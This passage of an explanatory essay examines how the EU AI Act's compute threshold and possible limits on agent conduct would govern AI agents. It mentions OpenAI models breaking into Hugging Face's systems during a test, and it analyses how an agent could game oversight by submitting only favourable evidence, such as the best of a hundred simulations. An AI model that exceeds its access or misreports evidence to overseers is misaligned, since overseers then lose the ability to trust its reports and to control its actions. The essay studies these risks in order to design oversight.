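The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. In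 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). There seems to be no public example yet of a developer rebutting the presumption, so it is hard to tell how much evidence would be enough.

The threshold can miss dangerous models as well as catch harmless ones. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a biology model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. The paper argues that the Commission could still impose the extra duties, because the Act lets it designate models below the threshold. This power serves the same purpose as the colleague's complaint about the scheduling assistant.

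### Limits on a model and limits on conduct

The compute used to train a model is the same whether the model books meeting rooms or runs a company's finances. The AI Act's compute-based presumption can identify models that deserve careful testing, but it can't distinguish an agent with access to ten systems from one with access to hundreds. A limit on conduct applies to each plan, so it would cover an agent that collects credentials even if the agent runs on a small model.

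The duties also fall on different people. The compute presumption affects the developer, who may never learn what a customer's agent is doing. A limit on conduct needs an overseer who can see the agent's plans, usually the company that deploys the agent. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model, but describes its thinking about agents as preliminary.

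The Act's duties and a limit on conduct also begin to apply at different times. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are placed on the market. In 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese lawyer points out that this may leave unreleased models outside the Act's duties, including the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap by counting a model's life from the start of its main training run, and they may require notification before training ends. But a limit on conduct would apply to a test agent from its first action, whether or not anyone planned to sell the model.

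### Evidence from the agent under review

The most serious objection to the combined design is that a capable agent may also be the best at producing rebuttal evidence. Suppose 20 percent of the plans above the threshold are harmful and the evidence is wrong 25 percent of the time. A favourable report lowers the chance of harm to 7.7 percent, which is low enough for approval. Now suppose the agent learns to get favourable reports for 60 percent of its harmful plans instead of 25 percent. A plan with a favourable report then has a 17 percent chance of being harmful, and the overseer should block it. If the agent could get a favourable report for any plan, the reports would be worthless because the chance of harm would stay at 20 percent.

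An agent could do this without forging anything, for instance by running a hundred simulations and submitting only the best one. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, similarly complains that AI companies decide which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that the law doesn't make them disclose that these are choices. An overseer could reduce the problem by choosing the tests in advance and requiring the agent to report every result.

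Independent testing would help more. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the Commission examines. It may appoint outside experts, and must consider whether they have had contracts with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. These powers are useful only if the Commission has enough staff to use them, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

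For an agent, the equivalent is evidence it can't influence, such as bookings that colleagues made before it arrived or tests on a system it can't reach. If only the agent can assess its plan, the overseer has nothing to check the assessment against and should leave the presumption in place. This would block some good plans, and more as agents become more capable than the people and systems that review them.

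### A threshold that goes out of date

The Act requires the Commission to update the compute threshold when necessary, because better methods let developers achieve the same capabilities with less computation. If the computation required halved every year, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations today would need 5 × 10²⁴ in two years, and the presumption would no longer cover it. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that the existing thresholds count only training, although a model can also become more capable when it uses more computation to answer each question. None of the regimes the paper examines attaches a duty to the computation used to answer questions.

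Comparing models with one another creates the opposite problem. The Commission says that the level for high-impact capabilities changes with the most advanced models of the day. A developer may therefore find it easier to rebut the presumption for an old model once newer ones have overtaken it, even if it can still help someone make a weapon. A threshold on agents would have the same fault if it depended on how much access other agents had, since it would rise as they all gained more.

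An absolute limit on credentials or servers avoids this, but what an agent can do within the limit depends on its abilities. The protein agent's company might know from experience that fewer than 9 percent of plans involving ten extra systems cause harm. After the company gives the agent a more capable model, the agent may be able to do far more with ten systems, so the company would have to estimate the figure again before relying on the old threshold.
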